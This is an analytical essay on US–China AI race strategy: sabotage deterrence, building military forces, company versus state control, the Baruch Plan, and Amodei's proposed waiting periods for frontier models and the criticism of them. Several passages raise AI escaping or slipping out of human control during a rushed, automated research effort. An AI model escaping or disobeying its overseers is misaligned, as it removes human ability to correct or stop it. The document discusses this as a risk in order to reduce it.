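The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak. A nuclear attack destroys a country, whereas sabotage might only delay an AI project by a few months. The leading state might accept that risk and keep spare data centres and copies of its models. It could also sabotage the follower, and if it had much better AI for hacking, it would probably do more damage than it suffered. So MAIM seems most stable when the two sides are close and least stable when one is far enough ahead to threaten dominance.

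### When racing provokes a reaction

Whether a follower attacks depends on how dangerous it thinks the lead is. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 20 percent chance that an American project will let the United States dominate China, and think sabotage would cut that to 10 percent. Sabotage is then worthwhile if its expected harm to China is less than a tenth of the harm of being dominated. Secret hacking could easily meet that condition. A missile attack on the United States could start a nuclear war, so it would be worthwhile only if Chinese leaders were almost certain that China would otherwise be dominated.

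A leading state that openly races for dominance raises that 20 percent, so Lalwani advises governments to be careful when talking publicly about wonder weapons and the need to be first. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown and declared that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If Chinese leaders take that literally, they have a reason to act early.

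Rival states may not believe that a lead in AI could give one country a decisive advantage. China's published plans treat AI more as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, than as a weapon, and a government that does not expect superintelligence has no reason to risk war over it. The argument that racing defeats itself therefore requires rivals to recognize the danger while they can still stop the leader, and to have an attack that works. If they don't recognize it, the leader might get further than Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

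A rival is more likely to react in a milder way than by going to war, but this would also hurt the leader. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states that are confident of their second strike are less likely to use AI in ways that make rapid escalation more likely. A leader that undermined this confidence could push its rival to automate its warning systems or let lower-ranking officers launch weapons, which would make the leader less safe even though its own weapons had improved.

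### From designs to forces

Even a brilliant weapon design has no military value until someone builds it in large enough numbers. American factories made about 26,000 aircraft in 1941 and 96,000 in 1944, less than a fourfold increase in three years, even though the country was fully mobilised for war and most of the designs were ordinary. AI-run factories could be faster, but a country would have to build them first.

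Let L be the leader's lead in time, B the time it needs to build the new forces, and C the time the follower needs to counter them once it has similar AI. The leader's forces are ready after B years and the counter is ready after L + C, so

time in which the leader can act unopposed = L + C − B

If the leader is one year ahead and needs three years to build a system that the follower can counter in one, the formula gives minus one year, meaning the follower is ready before the leader. If AI cut the building time to 18 months and countering still took a year, the leader would have a six-month advantage. Building speed can therefore matter as much as the lead. The formula overstates the leader's advantage, because a follower that sees new satellites or missile sites can start using decoys and camouflage at once, long before it has similar AI.

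Cyberattacks need no factories, but to disarm a rival the leader would still need the physical forces.

### Who controls the AI

Private companies, not the US government, own the leading American AI models. According to CFR, federal spending on nondefence AI research was about $3.3 billion in 2025, while private American investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. A company would also own the kind of powerful AI that Amodei, in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, likened to a country of 10 million people who are all Nobel Prize-level experts in any field.

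A modern AI company may refuse to work for the government, whereas the Manhattan Project did so from the start. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran. A president could try to force a company to cooperate in an emergency, but some researchers might leave, and a court fight could use up a lead of a few months.

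China's Communist Party has more control over the country's companies, and CFR counts this stable relationship as an advantage. It could shorten the delay between a new model and its military use, but it would not by itself produce a better model.

The AI may obey neither the company nor the state. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rushed, fully automated research effort would probably end with people losing control. A government that won the race but lost control of its AI would have no advantage to use. So the last months of a lead might be better used for safety work than for getting ahead in weapons.

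### Bargaining with a lead

A leader could also offer to give up part of its advantage in return for concessions. The United States tried this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States offered to destroy its bombs, but only after inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs, and it refused.

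An AI agreement would face the same problem of who goes first. Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign a treaty that benefits only the follower. But both sides could lose control of their AI, so each could gain from the other's caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be a modest start, and it would not require either side to slow down.

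### Spending the lead on caution

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become too fast for safety work to keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. But he did not want China to overtake the United States in the meantime.

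Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a frontier model much more capable than earlier ones to help improve its successors. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

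A rule that makes a company wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research would set it back only a little in a gradual takeoff, but by nearly the full 90 days in a very fast one. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, the company does in 90 days without it what it could have done in 75 days with it, so it loses 15 days. If the model would make research ten times as fast, the company loses 81 days.

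Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait that exempts safety research, and has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström objects that this is far too little. If AI were six generations away from escaping human control, six 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days. Häggström wants the company to stop, whatever its competitors do. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar also calls slowing down insufficient and promotes a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

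Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait delayed American companies by its full length and China did not wait too, a rule strict enough to allow a year of safety work could use up the whole lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries less about this because he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if China had to push the frontier forward by itself.

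Other critics think that the law would give too much power to the wrong people. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*) because large laboratories can afford fixed costs that makers of small custom models can't. This objection is weak against the wait itself, which would apply only to frontier models with much greater abilities, but stronger against the testing and paperwork if Congress wrote those rules too broadly. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, asks who would control the officials with power to stop a model. Amodei's answer to companies' misuse of AI does give the state more power over the technology, and a government that wanted dominance could use that power to speed up its own projects.

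It is also hard to check whether anyone waits. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training, and that the company decides what counts as safety research. Independent evaluators inside the company could help. There is some evidence that Anthropic will give up part of a lead, since it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later said the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. But that lead was over American competitors, which would also have to wait under the proposed law.

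An American law would not bind Chinese companies. *Beyond our control*, in The Business Times, reports that Amodei wants to slow them by other means and supports three bills to tighten export controls. His approach makes an agreement with Beijing harder. After his first essay, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. China would be unlikely to accept a slowdown it saw that way. Even if it did, each side would need inspectors who could tell whether the other was using its newest model for safety research or to build a successor.
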